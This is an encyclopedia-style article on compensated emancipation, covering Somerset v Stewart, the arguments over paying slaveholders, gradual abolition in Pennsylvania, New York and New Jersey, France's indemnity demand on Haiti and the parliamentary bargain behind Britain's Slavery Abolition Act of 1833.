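# Compensated emancipation and slaveholders' property claims in the abolition of slavery

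## Property in people and the question of payment

Compensated emancipation is the abolition of slavery on terms that give slaveholders money, labour or both for the people they can no longer hold. Britain's Parliament voted £20 million for colonial slaveholders in 1833, and the United States Congress paid owners in Washington DC in 1862. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery throughout the United States without compensating owners. Other governments made freed people compensate slaveholders themselves, often through years of unpaid work. The word "owner" here refers to a legal status at the time and does not imply endorsement.

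Each of these governments had to deal with property in people, which law and commerce had built up over generations, and many people besides planters had money in it.

### What an owner could do

In 1772 the barrister Francis Hargrave, arguing in the London case of *Somerset v. Stewart*, complained that a leading definition of slavery, service for life in return for bare necessities, omitted most of what slavery involved. An owner had power over the slave's body, short of killing him, took everything the slave's labour brought in, and could transfer him to anyone. The slave's descendants passed from father to son in the owner's family with the rest of the estate.

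American states wrote the same powers into their codes. Harriet Beecher Stowe's chapter *What Is Slavery* collects several of these laws. Louisiana let a master sell a slave and dispose of the slave's person and labour. South Carolina classed slaves as "chattels personal", meaning movable goods, which went to the executors when an owner died. The *Civil Code of the State of Louisiana* (1825) also gave an enslaved woman's children to her owner, whether or not she was married.

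An owner with no work for a person could rent that person out, and the hirer took over the owner's authority along with the labour. Murray's *State v. Mann* recounts the leading American case. John Mann, a North Carolinian, rented a woman named Lydia, whipped her for a trifling offence, and shot her when she tried to escape. A jury convicted him of assault and battery, but in 1829 the state's supreme court sided with him. Judge Thomas Ruffin's opinion, which NCpedia prints with notes, gave anyone in "possession and command" of a slave the same authority as the master.

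Some enslaved people bought their own freedom at an agreed or appraised price, a practice called self-purchase. They bargained from a weak position because their savings legally belonged to their masters. In *François v. Lobrano*, an 1845 Louisiana case, an enslaved man had paid $500 toward his freedom to an owner who then transferred him to others. His lawyer valued him at $800 and argued that he now owned five-eighths of himself and was due five-eighths of his wages, which would more than cover the balance. The court rejected the argument, holding that nobody could be partly free and that a slave could own nothing until emancipation was complete.

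Owners' power to borrow against enslaved people probably mattered most to the politics of abolition. A mortgage gave the lender a claim on them if the loan went unpaid. In 1732 Parliament made "houses, lands, Negroes" in the American colonies liable for their owners' debts. Samuel Estwick quoted the statute at length in *Considerations on the Negroe Cause Commonly So Called*, a pamphlet defending owners' rights. Long-term plantation mortgages became routine after the Act. A century later Louisiana banks issued mortgages on enslaved people and drew in investors from the northern states, Britain and continental Europe, according to *The Business of Slavery and the Rise of American Capitalism, 1815-1860*. In South Carolina the lenders included a parish vestry.

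Families also drew private incomes from slave property. Draper, in *The Price of Emancipation* (2009), describes how British owners used it to fund marriage settlements, annuities and legacies, so that claims on a single estate accumulated over generations and the heir's could rank last. Sir William Young, a governor of Tobago, had owned five West Indian estates. When one of his grandsons applied for compensation in the 1830s, the money went to mortgagees and others with prior claims.

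Governments also had a financial stake in slavery. Britain taxed the slave trade, and the Act of 1732 allowed the Crown to recover debts out of a planter's slaves. The Crown also owned people itself, since, as Estwick pointed out, an Act of 1765 transferred to it the slaves attached to certain British possessions in West Africa. A law that freed a planter's slaves would also remove the security for his loans, and it might affect a widow in England living on an annuity from his estate as soon as it affected him.

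### The forms a settlement could take

Any abolition law had to set a date for freedom and determine who would bear the loss. A legislature could free everyone at once or abolish slavery gradually, usually by freeing people only at a set age or after a term of service. Gradual abolition usually relied on a free-womb law, which partly reversed the rule in Louisiana's code. It declared children born to enslaved mothers free but bound them to serve the mother's owner until a set age. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 set that age at twenty-eight and did not free people who were already enslaved.

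A free-womb law compensates the owner with the labour of children born to enslaved mothers instead of money from the treasury, so it can look like abolition without payment. The owner keeps the mother for life and has her child's labour well into adulthood. He gives up the child's work after that age and his claim on the next generation.

Apprenticeship worked on the same principle over a shorter period. Under Britain's Act of 1833, most freed people owed unpaid labour to their former owners, who also received money. According to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, children under six became free on 1 August 1834, and the remaining enslaved people in the British Caribbean at midnight on 31 July 1838. Under self-purchase, the freed person paid directly in cash. Under an indemnity, a payment to make good a loss, a whole population of freed people could pay through their taxes,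 as happened in Haiti after France demanded money for its former colonists in 1825.

When a government compensated slaveholders, taxpayers bore the cost, including later taxpayers if it borrowed the money. Without compensation, the loss fell first on the slaveholder. Abolition freed any people he had pledged as collateral but did not cancel the debt, so he still owed the full sum. If he had no other assets to pay it with, the lender lost the money. American slaveholders could argue that uncompensated abolition was a "taking", a government seizure of private property for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation".

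### Somerset v. Stewart and the reach of local law

Whether a government owed slaveholders compensation for ending slavery depended partly on the legal source of their property right. On that point, lawyers repeatedly returned to Somerset v Stewart (1772), in which Francis Hargrave had argued for James Somerset's freedom.

James Somerset had been Charles Stewart's slave in Virginia. Stewart brought him to England on business, and Somerset left his service and refused to go back. Stewart had him seized and confined on a ship in the Thames that was bound for Jamaica, where he was to be sold. A writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to justify a detention, brought the captain before the Court of King's Bench.

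One of Somerset's lawyers, Alleyne, argued that slavery "is not a natural, 'tis a municipal relation". He meant that it existed under the law of a particular place and lapsed when a person entered a country without such a law. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, approved the distinction. He said English courts would enforce a contract for the sale of a slave and make the buyer pay, but this case concerned the man himself. A master could hold someone by force for sale abroad only if the law of the place where he did so allowed it. Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law laid down by human authority rather than moral or political reasoning. English law did not allow Somerset to be held for sale abroad, so the court discharged him.

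In Somerset's case, counsel for the captain put the number of slaves in England at about 14,000. Mansfield reckoned that, at £50 a head, the ruling could cost owners more than £700,000. According to Kaufmann's encyclopaedia entry *English Common Law, Slavery and* (2008), he had told a lawyer in an earlier case that he would rather leave the question unsettled, for fear of what would follow if masters lost their property by bringing slaves to England. In Somerset's case, he said that neither compassion nor inconvenience could decide the matter, and he advised the merchants to take their worries to Parliament.

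The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. It gave enslaved people in England a right not to be forcibly removed from the country, as IALS explains, but it did not emancipate them or free them to work for any employer. Slavery in the colonies continued as before. In 1827 an English admiralty judge held that a woman named Grace, who had lived in England, became a slave again when she returned to Antigua.

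The principle that only positive law could make a person into property created difficulties for both sides of the later argument about compensation. It implied that a legislature could end the property by changing the law. But it also implied that a legislature had helped create the property, so owners could ask why they alone should pay for the public's change of mind.

### Four arguments about payment

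Estwick pressed that point early. He wrote to refute the case for Somerset's freedom and wanted owners to keep their slaves, not to be bought out, but his pamphlet contains most of what later claimants needed. He said he would speak of commercial property instead of slavery. Whatever the condition of the enslaved, he wrote, "it is Great Britain and not America that is responsible for it." Parliament had promoted the African trade and allowed slaves to be seized for their owners' debts. When it took over the Royal African Company's assets in 1752, it granted money to compensate the company for its charter, forts, stores and slaves. That gave claimants a British precedent for paying an owner for people, eighty-one years before the settlement of 1833.

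By the 1820s the planters' lobby, the Society of West India Planters and Merchants, had moved from defending property in people to seeking compensation for it. History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-Ownership* (2014) quotes its 1823 resolution that, whatever the slave's abstract right to freedom, "it cannot affect in the case before us, the Title of Master to Compensation." The lobby argued that owners had bought in good faith into a lawful trade, and that widows, children, annuitants and mortgagees depended on them.

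A person could oppose slavery and still accept slaveholders' claim to compensation. John Stuart Mill thought that property in human beings had no place in a just society. But he wrote in his *Political Economy* that where the state had expressly legalised it, and generations had bought and inherited under that sanction, "it is another wrong, in abolishing the property, not to make full compensation."

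The legality of slavery does not by itself justify compensating owners, because governments often change laws at somebody's expense. Mill thought it absurd to claim compensation for a change in a tariff, which everyone knows may vary from year to year. In judging such claims, he asked whether the law had made an abuse into an institution or had only licensed it occasionally. Colonial slavery was plainly an institution. But the argument for compensation also assumes that owners had good reason to expect slavery to last, which is much harder to say of someone who bought people in the late 1820s, when the planters' own lobby was already resigned to abolition.

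American abolitionists denied that slaveholders had any property claim to compensate. The American Anti-Slavery Society's *Declaration of Sentiments*, adopted in Philadelphia in 1833, the year of Britain's Act, opposed paying planters because it would surrender "the great fundamental principle, that man cannot hold property in man". It held that laws allowing slavery were void before God and that freeing a slave was "not wronging the master, but righting the slave". Estwick had nearly conceded the premise when he allowed that property in Negroes was perhaps a right "established by power, and maintained by force", but he thought that such questions were for speculative thinkers and that a court should look only at the statutes.

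The abolitionist position needs a standard above statute that can void a title courts had enforced for generations. Yet in the same declaration, the Society conceded that each state had the exclusive right to legislate on slavery within its borders. These positions are consistent only if a law can bind in practice without giving the owner a moral title.

Owners who had bought enslaved people are a harder case. Someone who innocently buys stolen goods can ordinarily be made to return them and must recover the money from the seller. But the chain of slave sales led back to a trade that Parliament had promoted, so an owner with no just title to a person might still have had a grievance against the state for encouraging the purchase. The Society argued separately that emancipation would destroy only "nominal" property, because free labourers would be worth twice as much to their old masters.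 That is a forecast about wages and work, and it could prove wrong without affecting the principle.

The argument for paying slaveholders to secure a peaceful and early abolition does not depend on their having valid title to the people they enslaved, just as a family that pays a ransom does not admit that the kidnapper owns the hostage. Mill praised the Act of 1833 partly on these grounds. He admired it for its practical good as well as its virtue, and thought that few nations had ever acted better. A commentary from Liberty Fund (2015) interprets him as holding that a society can leave even an immoral status quo only through a trade. Judging by Mill's own words, this reading seems slightly too pragmatic, since he also thought that compensation was owed, but the bargaining argument holds whatever his view was.

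If payment is a ransom, there is no particular reason it should equal market value. The sum is whatever the owners will accept, and it rises with their power to obstruct or fight. The argument also assumes that they will sell and that the public can afford the price. In 1839, an opponent of abolition in the United States Senate multiplied three million slaves by $400 to get $1,200 million. He presented the figure as an obstacle and added that only the abolitionists or the free states could justly be taxed to raise it. The American Anti-Slavery Society objected to the transaction itself, on the grounds that slavery was a crime "and therefore is not an article to be sold".

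The American Anti-Slavery Society's 1833 declaration concluded its case against paying planters by arguing that any compensation should go to "the outraged and guiltless slaves" rather than to the people who had robbed them. The argument rested on every man's right to the products of his own labour, which masters had taken from the slaves daily without redress.

Turning this claim into a payment would have required deciding whether the debt fell on the master who kept the wages or the state that let him, and how to calculate it. The law at the time also barred enslaved people from owning anything, including a debt owed to them, as François's lawyer discovered, so a legislature would have had to recognise the claim retroactively. It could have done so and still paid the owners, since a state that accepted responsibility for its slave laws was at least as answerable to the people enslaved under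 them as to their owners.

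## Settlements paid for by the freed: the northern United States and Haiti

When slavery ended in the northern United States and in Haiti, the people who had been enslaved received no compensation, and they or their children had to compensate the slaveholders. In Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey they did so through decades of unpaid labour, and in Haiti through public money raised from the whole population.

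### The free-womb laws

Pennsylvania's assembly passed its Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery on 1 March 1780, by 34 votes to 21. In the preamble, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, the legislators recalled their abhorrence of the condition that Britain's "arms and tyranny" had tried to impose on them. The act freed people already enslaved only if their owners failed to register them, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*.

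*The Pennsylvania Gradual Abolition Act, 1780*, printed in American Legal History to the 1860s, bound children to serve their mother's owner or his "assigns" until they turned twenty-eight. "Assigns" meant anyone to whom he transferred their service, so he could sell the years a child still had to serve. The Act entitled these children to the same conditions as servants indentured for four years, and to the same goods on leaving, such as the tools of their trade, though their term was seven times as long. The first of them turned twenty-eight in March 1808.

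New York and New Jersey acted later and had more people to free. According to *Slavery in the United States*, New York had just over 20,000 slaves at the time of the Revolution and New Jersey close to 12,000, together most of the enslaved population of the North. OLLI-DC, an adult-education programme in Washington, describes New York's law as modelled on Pennsylvania's. New York and New Jersey both released daughters at a younger age than sons.

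| State | Children born after | Daughters served until | Sons served until | People already enslaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 1 March 1780 | 28 | 28 | Remained slaves for life if registered |
| New York | 4 July 1799 | 25 | 28 | Remained slaves until 1827, under a further law of 1817 |
| New Jersey | 4 July 1804 | 21 | 25 | Remained slaves, or from 1846 "apprentices", for life |

Pennsylvania's Act left it unclear whether a child born to a bound woman before she turned twenty-eight also had to serve for twenty-eight years. The state's supreme court settled this only in 1826, when it held in *Miller v. Dwilling* that such a child was free from birth. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin 1973) quotes the court's reasoning that servitude might otherwise pass from one generation to the next "to the end of the world".

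In 1781 a new legislature considered a bill to repeal or weaken the Act. The bill failed, partly because black Pennsylvanians petitioned and protested against it. The commentary in Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania* calls the Act a mostly successful pioneering effort but criticizes the twenty-eight-year term as far too long and too profitable to masters. The profit depended on how much a child cost to raise and when the child's work began to cover that cost.

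### What a bound child was worth to an owner

According to Goldin, the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that enslaved girls began to earn slaveholders more than their keep cost at age seven and a half, and boys at eight and a half.

Suppose, using invented round figures, that a boy costs his mother's owner $10 a year more than he produces until he turns eight. He then yields a surplus of $5 a year until he is fifteen, $20 a year until he is twenty-one, and $40 a year until he goes free at twenty-eight. By then the owner has spent $80 on him and taken $435 from his labor.

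The owner spent the $80 long before he saw most of the return. Goldin allowed for this delay with an interest rate of 10 per cent, which appears to have been the return on owning slaves. Discounted to the day of birth, the early costs come to $58.70 and the later surpluses to $64.40. The owner recovers his outlay with interest at about the boy's twenty-sixth birthday, and the last two years are profit. Economic historians have also put the average break-even age for a slave raised from birth at 26.

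Goldin suggests, crediting the idea to Engerman, that the service ages in New York and New Jersey reflected a calculation of this kind. If a newborn bound to serve until a certain age had a negative value to the owner, the owner would do best to abandon the child. If the value was well above zero, few owners would abandon children, but the children would serve longer than necessary. Setting the age so that this value was zero would keep the number of orphans low and still free the children fairly early. In the example, an owner who had to release the boy at twenty-one would lose $23.30 and so have reason to abandon him.

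The lower ages for daughters fit Goldin's reading, because girls began to earn sooner than boys and produced more than boys did until they were nineteen. Her reading explains less well why New York and New Jersey, neighbours with similar farms, set service ages that differed by three years for sons and four for daughters. Legislators could have arrived at such ages by bargaining between owners and abolitionists, without calculating the price of a newborn.

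Newborns made up a small part of an owner's wealth. Goldin used Maryland slave prices to estimate the price of a child who would serve only until twenty-five or twenty-eight. She discounted the price of an adult of that age back to birth and subtracted the result from the price of a newborn slave. The amount subtracted is the owner's loss under the law, about $21 if a man of twenty-eight sold for $300.

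The same method gives a rough estimate of how much of his property an owner kept. Suppose an owner has a man and a woman priced at $300 each, and the woman has four children, born one, four, seven and ten years after the law passes. He loses each child at twenty-eight, when each would have sold for $300. Discounted to the date of the law, the four losses total about $52, less than 9 per cent of the $600. Leaving grandchildren aside, he keeps more than nine-tenths of his wealth without any payment from the treasury.

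Fogel and Engerman titled their study of gradual emancipation *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices*. In earlier work, they had divided the price of an enslaved woman into the part that reflected her own work and the part that reflected the children she might bear. A free-womb law reduced only the part for children and did not affect the price of the men an owner already held.

These sums depend heavily on the interest rate. Without interest, the boy in the example has repaid his upbringing by the age of seventeen and works eleven more years for nothing. Charging him interest treats his childhood as a loan from the owner, though he never agreed to borrow and his parents' unpaid work had helped produce the food he ate. If their labour had already covered his keep, he owed the owner nothing, and everything he produced above his keep until twenty-eight compensated the owner for abolition.

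A fixed term also gave owners a motive to work people harder, because they would not benefit from a servant's health after the release date. Goldin infers from the detailed protections in Britain's Act of 1833 that Parliament understood this danger. The act sent officials to the colonies to enforce those protections during apprenticeship.

### Sales before the freedom date

An owner could recover what he lost under the law by sending people to a state where slavery had no end date. The incentive grew as the date of freedom approached. When the boy in the example turns twenty-six, his last two years of service are worth about $76, but a buyer who could hold him for life would pay about $324.

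This trade was illegal, so its size is hard to establish. Edgar McManus, a historian of slavery in New York whom Goldin cites, put the gain from smuggling an able-bodied slave south at £40, after commissions, insurance and shipping. Pennsylvania's assembly passed an act in 1788 to close loopholes in its own law, including one that allowed pregnant women to be taken out of the state to give birth.

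Goldin tried to estimate from the census how many slaves New York owners had freed, abandoned as children or smuggled south. New York had 20,343 slaves in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. Had their number grown by 20 per cent a decade, as she assumed, there would have been about 19,200 more in 1820 than the census recorded. McManus thought the evidence pointed to smuggling.

The figure of 19,200 is probably much too high for any of these things. Children born after July 1799 were legally free, though bound to serve, so a census that followed the law would not have counted them as slaves. Without new births, the enslaved population would have shrunk through deaths alone. Goldin's figures for the previous decade do not have this problem, because New York's law had not yet taken effect for most of those years. They show a shortfall of about 5,000, which she attributes partly to owners who expected abolition.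 After 1817, when the state promised that everyone still enslaved would be free within ten years, owners of adults had the same reason to sell them south as owners of bound children did.

### France's demand on Haiti

Haitians had ended slavery themselves before France asked them to pay for it. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted in 1791, and slavery there ended in 1793. France's revolutionary Convention abolished it throughout the French colonies the next year. Napoleon later sent an army to restore French authority. The former slaves and their allies defeated it in November 1803 and declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

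Haiti's own leaders first raised the idea of paying France, according to *La double dette d'Haïti (1825-2025)* (Ackermann-Koenigs, Bessone and colleagues, 2025), a study for a French foundation on the memory of slavery. No major power had recognised the country, and France still treated it as a rebel colony. President Alexandre Pétion suggested an indemnity in 1814, and in 1821 his successor, Jean-Pierre Boyer, offered one in return for recognition. Former colonists had influence in the French government, which wanted a protectorate over Haiti as well as money.

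After he became king, Charles X gave up negotiating and issued an ordinance on 17 April 1825. The ordinance, which did not use the name Haiti, required the "present inhabitants of the French part of Saint-Domingue" to pay 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists, in five equal annual instalments starting that December. It also required Haitian ports to charge French ships half the usual duties. The king granted Haiti independence on these conditions, although the country had already governed itself for twenty-one years.

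Baron de Mackau carried the ordinance to Port-au-Prince. Boyer's government refused at first but accepted on 11 July under threat from the French navy, according to the Haitian outlet Le Quotidien 509. Mackau had also hinted that France might adjust the terms. Boyer had his own reasons to settle, since recognition would end Haiti's isolation and secure the estates that Haitians had taken from the colonists. His 1821 offer shows that he would have paid something without a fleet offshore, but not that he would have paid as much as the sum Charles X fixed without him.

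The 150 million francs represented a tenth of the supposed 1789 value of the colonists' property. The Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage (2024) explains that the French based this valuation on the estates' revenue that year. Slaves had produced that revenue, so the valuation included their labour as well as the land. The indemnity therefore charged Haitians, most of them former slaves or their descendants, partly for themselves.

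### The loan, the default and the treaty of 1838

The first instalment of 30 million francs equalled Haiti's export earnings for 1823. The government could not pay it, so it borrowed 30 million at 6 per cent interest from a group of Paris bankers that included Jacques Laffitte. The bankers kept 6 million in fees, so Haiti owed interest on 30 million but received only 24 million, an effective rate of 7.5 per cent. Historians call the indemnity and the loan together the "double debt". The loan replaced one instalment of the indemnity with a debt of the same size, so only the fees added to the total, bringing it to 156 million.

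Haiti missed the second instalment and defaulted on the loan. Laffitte had obtained an unlawful guarantee of the loan from the French government in 1826. In 1830, by then a minister, he used it to have the Treasury cover 4 million francs of the lenders' losses. After Charles X fell that year, Boyer asked France to cancel the rest of the indemnity, but the new king, Louis-Philippe, refused.

In 1838, after years without payments and a French audit of Haiti's finances, France and Haiti signed a treaty that cut the indemnity from 150 million francs to 90 million. Haiti had thirty years to pay the 60 million still outstanding, an average of 2 million francs a year, or a fifteenth of the original instalment.

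The burden per person was still very heavy. Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues put it at more than 200 francs per Haitian under the original terms and 120 after the treaty. They compare it with a French law, also from April 1825, that compensated nobles and others for estates lost in the Revolution and cost 30 francs per French person.

Haiti at first shipped the money to France as coin in iron-bound chests, and the shipments provoked protests. From 1847, the payments came directly out of Haiti's export revenues.

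### Payments to the former colonists

A French law of 30 April 1826 set up a commission to divide the money. Its members, former colonists and people close to the king, took eight years to review nearly 20,000 claims and accepted about 12,000. Claimants had to show that they or their families had lost property under the Haitian constitution of 1805, which barred white people from owning any, and that they owned none in Haiti when they applied. A state deposit bank, the Caisse des dépôts et consignations, paid successful claimants as money arrived from Haiti, so the default delayed their payments too.

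Many recipients had inherited their claims. Domingino reproduces an entry from the commission's published lists for René-Adolphe, comte de Damas, the sole heir of a planter named Claude Collet. The commission awarded him 125,819.67 francs, a tenth of the estimated 1789 value of a sugar plantation and a second estate growing food near Fort Dauphin. Other claimants sat in the Chamber of Peers and the Chamber of Deputies, and their rank helps explain why the French government pressed the demand for so long. The comte de Laborde was one of the few beneficiaries who publicly called the indemnity exorbitant.

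When France abolished slavery in its other colonies, French taxpayers bore the cost of compensating slaveholders, whereas only Haitians paid the colonists of Saint-Domingue. In 1849 France awarded the slaveholders 126 million francs from its Treasury, according to *Proposition de loi visant à la réparation des préjudices* (Gustave, Arrighi and colleagues, 2026), a reparations bill put before the French National Assembly.

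### Modern estimates and the French-Haitian review

Sources disagree on when Haiti finished paying. The French website Actu Alt Plus gives a total of 112 million francs, with the last payment in 1947, while a French deputy, Cadalen (2026), in *Commission historique franco-haïtienne*, dates the end to 1952. The dates may differ because of later borrowing. If Haiti cleared an old loan with a new one, payment could be said to have ended when either loan was paid off.

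Gustave and colleagues cite a *New York Times* estimate that Haiti's payments amount to $560 million in present-day money. They also cite the newspaper's estimate that Haiti lost $15 billion to $21 billion in growth because it could not invest that money at home. The lost growth is 27 to 38 times the payments, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what the money would have earned in Haiti over two centuries, which nobody can observe. The $560 million is a firmer basis for a claim to restitution, but a claim for that sum alone would leave out what Haiti lost by going without the money for two centuries.

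On 17 April 2025, the ordinance's bicentenary, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged in a statement that the demand had "placed a price on the freedom of a young nation" (Macron 2025, *April 17, 1825*). He announced a joint commission of French and Haitian historians to study the countries' past and make recommendations to both governments. He did not directly address Haiti's demands for reparations (Nouvian and Corbet 2025, *France says it was unjust to Haiti*). The historians Gusti-Klara Gaillard-Pourchet, for Haiti, and Yves Saint-Geours, for France, were to lead the commission. Its recommendations are due by December 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France and Haiti* (2026).

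No report had appeared by early that month. In February, *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* (Odigène, 2026) described friction over funding between the commission and a separate Haitian committee that is building the country's case for restitution. Gaillard-Pourchet disputed parts of the article. In July, Cadalen asked the French government who else sat on the commission, why it had published nothing and what its timetable was.

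On 3 December 2026, without waiting for the historians, the National Assembly passed Steevy Gustave's bill at first reading by 134 votes to none, with 49 abstentions. The bill would set up one expert committee on reparations for slavery in general and another to assess how much the French state owes Haiti for the indemnity and how it might return the money. It would create no right to payment, as HaitiLibre points out. Its chances in the Senate are doubtful because members from the right and centre fear that it could expose the state to a financial claim.

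## Britain's Act of 1833: the bargain in Parliament

The British government first proposed that freed people in its colonies help pay for their own emancipation, much as Haitians were paying France. In the summer of 1833, Parliament moved the cash cost to British taxpayers but still required most freed people to work for their former owners without wages. These terms followed ten years of argument over slaveholders' property.

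### Resistance, revolt and reform

In May 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the House of Commons, proposed to free all children born to enslaved mothers after a set date. George Canning, the leader of the Commons, persuaded the House to adopt his own resolutions instead. Baker's article for the History of Parliament, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, quotes Canning's conditions that emancipation be compatible with the well-being of the slaves, the safety of the colonies and "a fair and equitable consideration of the interests of private property". Slave owners later cited the resolutions as a promise.

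Canning left reform to the colonial legislatures, which slaveholders dominated. In 1826 the government sent them eight bills to improve the treatment of slaves, and no colony adopted any of them. The planters also had a strong lobby in Parliament, the West India Interest, many of whose members owned plantations. It defended both slavery and the duties that protected colonial sugar and coffee from foreign competition.

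At Christmas 1831 about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. The colonial authorities put down the rising brutally, and reports of the killing strengthened calls in the Commons for immediate emancipation. Buxton later read to the Commons statements that leaders of the rising had made before their execution. One leader had sworn not to work after Christmas "without satisfaction for my labour". Planters had long warned that emancipation would cause bloodshed, but Buxton could now argue that Britain would lose the colonies if it delayed.

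The Reform Act of 1832 weakened the West India Interest by abolishing most of the "rotten boroughs", seats with very few voters where planters had placed allies. At the election that followed, the abolitionist Agency Committee asked candidates to pledge support for immediate abolition. More than 200 who did so won seats, well short of a majority in a House of 658. Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 30 May 1833 includes a complaint from the planters' side that the lost boroughs had given the colonies their only voice in Parliament. Jamaica's Assembly had already declared that any attempt by the new House to dictate to the island would be "tyranny and not legislation".

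Viscount Howick, the junior minister for the colonies, dismissed the owners' claims to compensation. His plan was to free all enslaved people at once and use a land tax to push them into wage labour. The government did not adopt it. Howick resigned, and Edward Stanley, who became Colonial Secretary in 1833, brought forward a different plan.

### From a loan to a grant

Stanley presented his plan on 14 May 1833, in a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Enslaved people would become apprentices for twelve years and work three-quarters of each working day for their former owners in return for food, clothing and lodging. The planters would receive a loan of £15 million, ten times Stanley's estimate of their yearly profits.

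Apprentices could use the remaining quarter of the day to earn wages and buy their freedom. The owner would set a price on each apprentice and offer yearly wages of one-twelfth of that price for the spare time, so an owner who priced a man at £36 would have to offer him £3 a year. Stanley expected this to keep owners honest, since one who set a high price would have to offer high wages, and one who set a low price would have to let the apprentice go cheaply. But because wages and price moved together, a man who worked all his spare time for his owner would need twelve years to buy himself at any valuation, and a low price would help him only if someone else paid better.

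Stanley thought it would be unjust to ask the planters to repay the loan, so the money would have to come from the freed people's labour or from British revenue. He favoured taking some of it from the freed people's wages, believing this would teach them industry and self-denial. Howick objected that the masters had no claim on the slaves, whatever claim they might have on the country. The slaves, he said, "can have incurred no debt by having been the victims of violence and wrong," and might even claim compensation from their masters.

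Howick also tried to show how little the apprentices would get for their work. He reckoned that their supplies cost a Jamaican planter about twopence per working day, while three-quarters of a day's labour from a hired gang cost two shillings and sixpence, fifteen times as much. His figures probably exaggerate the ordinary owner's gain, since they imply a profit of about £36 a year on each worker, nearly as much as the £37 10s. that Stanley later gave as the average value of a slave. Planters probably hired gangs for heavy work that only the strongest could do.

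By 1 June the government planned to pay the loan's interest of £600,000 a year with an extra duty on sugar. The Spectator, a London weekly, wrote that nobody in England expected the planters to repay a shilling, and that ministers should admit they were offering compensation. The owners wanted more. A petition from 1,800 bankers, merchants and others in the City of London accepted emancipation in principle, but warned that taking slaves without compensation would set a precedent for taking other kinds of property.

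On 10 June, Stanley asked the Commons for a grant of £20 million in place of the loan. According to Hansard, he valued all the slaves in the colonies at £30 million, and the share of that value the plan would take from owners at nearly £15 million. But the West India body had told him that £15 million was not enough and that, on those terms, it would not help keep colonial trade going. For £20 million, it promised "full concurrence" and its influence over the colonial legislatures. Stanley conceded that the larger sum might exceed the owners' loss. Thomas Gisborne, a member who supported fair compensation, protested that the minister had "three times changed his course".

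By Stanley's own account, the last £5 million paid for cooperation. When the debate resumed the next day, John Jervis, an opponent of the grant, said the government might as well spend public money on winning over members of Parliament. Stanley spoke next and compared the payment to buying the goodwill that comes with business premises.

Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 11 June covers the main debate on the money. Several members objected that ministers had refused to cut the taxes on houses, windows and malt but could find £20 million for planters. Another objection was that a higher sugar duty would fall on working families. Jervis also argued that nobody had proved a loss, since owners would profit from the change if free labour was cheaper than slave labour, as some supporters of the plan believed. Stanley answered that hiring horses might be cheaper than keeping them, but that this did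 not entitle a friend to take your horses and charge you for the advice.

George Pryme, the member for Cambridge, argued that British law had recognised ownership of the people whom planters imported but never of their children. Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, so on this view owners had title to almost no one under twenty-six. Pryme did not take the argument to its conclusion, and considered £17 million full compensation. Charles Buller proposed letting slaves buy their freedom in instalments. He calculated that this would take six years and require only £4 million or £5 million to compensate the planters. Lord Sandon, who spoke for the owners' interests, wanted £25 million.

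The House rejected a reduction to £15 million by 304 votes to 56 and approved the £20 million by 286 to 77. It also rejected, without a count, a proposal to charge the expense to property in Britain.

### Labour as part of the price

Apprenticeship faced stronger opposition than the grant. On 10 June the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell had moved that apprentices should work "for wages", and lost by 324 votes to 42. The abolitionists tried again on 24 July, when the bill was about to go into committee. According to Hansard, Buxton told the House that planters who had been bankrupt in April were now solvent. He said he would pay £20 million for complete emancipation, but not for apprenticeship. O'Connell complained that the country was "paying twice over".

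Stanley agreed that apprenticeship "formed part of the compensation by which the planter was to be indemnified". Ministers also defended it as a preparation for freedom and a way to keep the sugar estates working. But if preparation had been the only purpose, the apprentices could have kept what they earned. In May, Howick had suggested that if they had to be forced to work, the proceeds should be spent for their benefit, perhaps on schools.

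A simple example, with mostly invented figures, gives a rough idea of what apprentices' labour was worth to owners. Suppose a worker priced at £40 produces £6 10s. a year and costs £2 10s. to keep (Stanley's figure). As a slave, he earns his owner £4 a year. As an apprentice, he owes his owner only three-quarters of his labour but costs as much to keep, so the owner's profit falls to just under £2 8s. Twelve years of that profit, discounted at 10 per cent, are worth about £16 at the start, or two-fifths of the man's price. Six years are worth about £10, or a quarter. The owner received this labour in addition to a share of the £20 million.

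Buxton moved that Parliament should place no restraint on freed people for the sake of their masters' financial interests. His motion narrowly failed, 158 to 151. The next day Stanley cut the apprenticeship of field workers from twelve years to seven, and that of other workers from seven to five. The new terms counted from 1833, a year before apprenticeship was to begin, so they required six and four years of actual apprenticeship.

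Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 25 July records West India members angrily accusing the government of breaking a contract. Stanley replied that the agreement had bound ministers to propose twelve years, but not Parliament to accept them. The owner in the example would have lost about £6 by the change. Parliament did not increase the £20 million to make up for it, but the planters' representatives did not abandon the settlement.

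### The terms of the Act

The bill became law on 28 August 1833 and took effect on 1 August 1834. Its preamble, in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, promised owners "reasonable Compensation" for losing "their Right to such Services", meaning their slaves' services. This wording let Parliament pay for a right to labour without declaring that one person could own another, a question Stanley had declined to discuss.

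The right to an apprentice's services was still much like property. Under section 10, an employer could sell it or leave it in a will, though no transfer could separate an apprentice from a husband, wife, parent or child. Section 9 prohibited the removal of apprentices from their colony, which barred the kind of trade in which New York owners had sold people south before they were due to be freed.

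Field workers had to serve until 1 August 1840, for up to forty-five hours a week. Everyone else, including domestic servants, had to serve until 1 August 1838, and the Act set no weekly limit on their hours. Employers had to provide the same food, clothing, lodging and medical care that colonial law had required for slaves.

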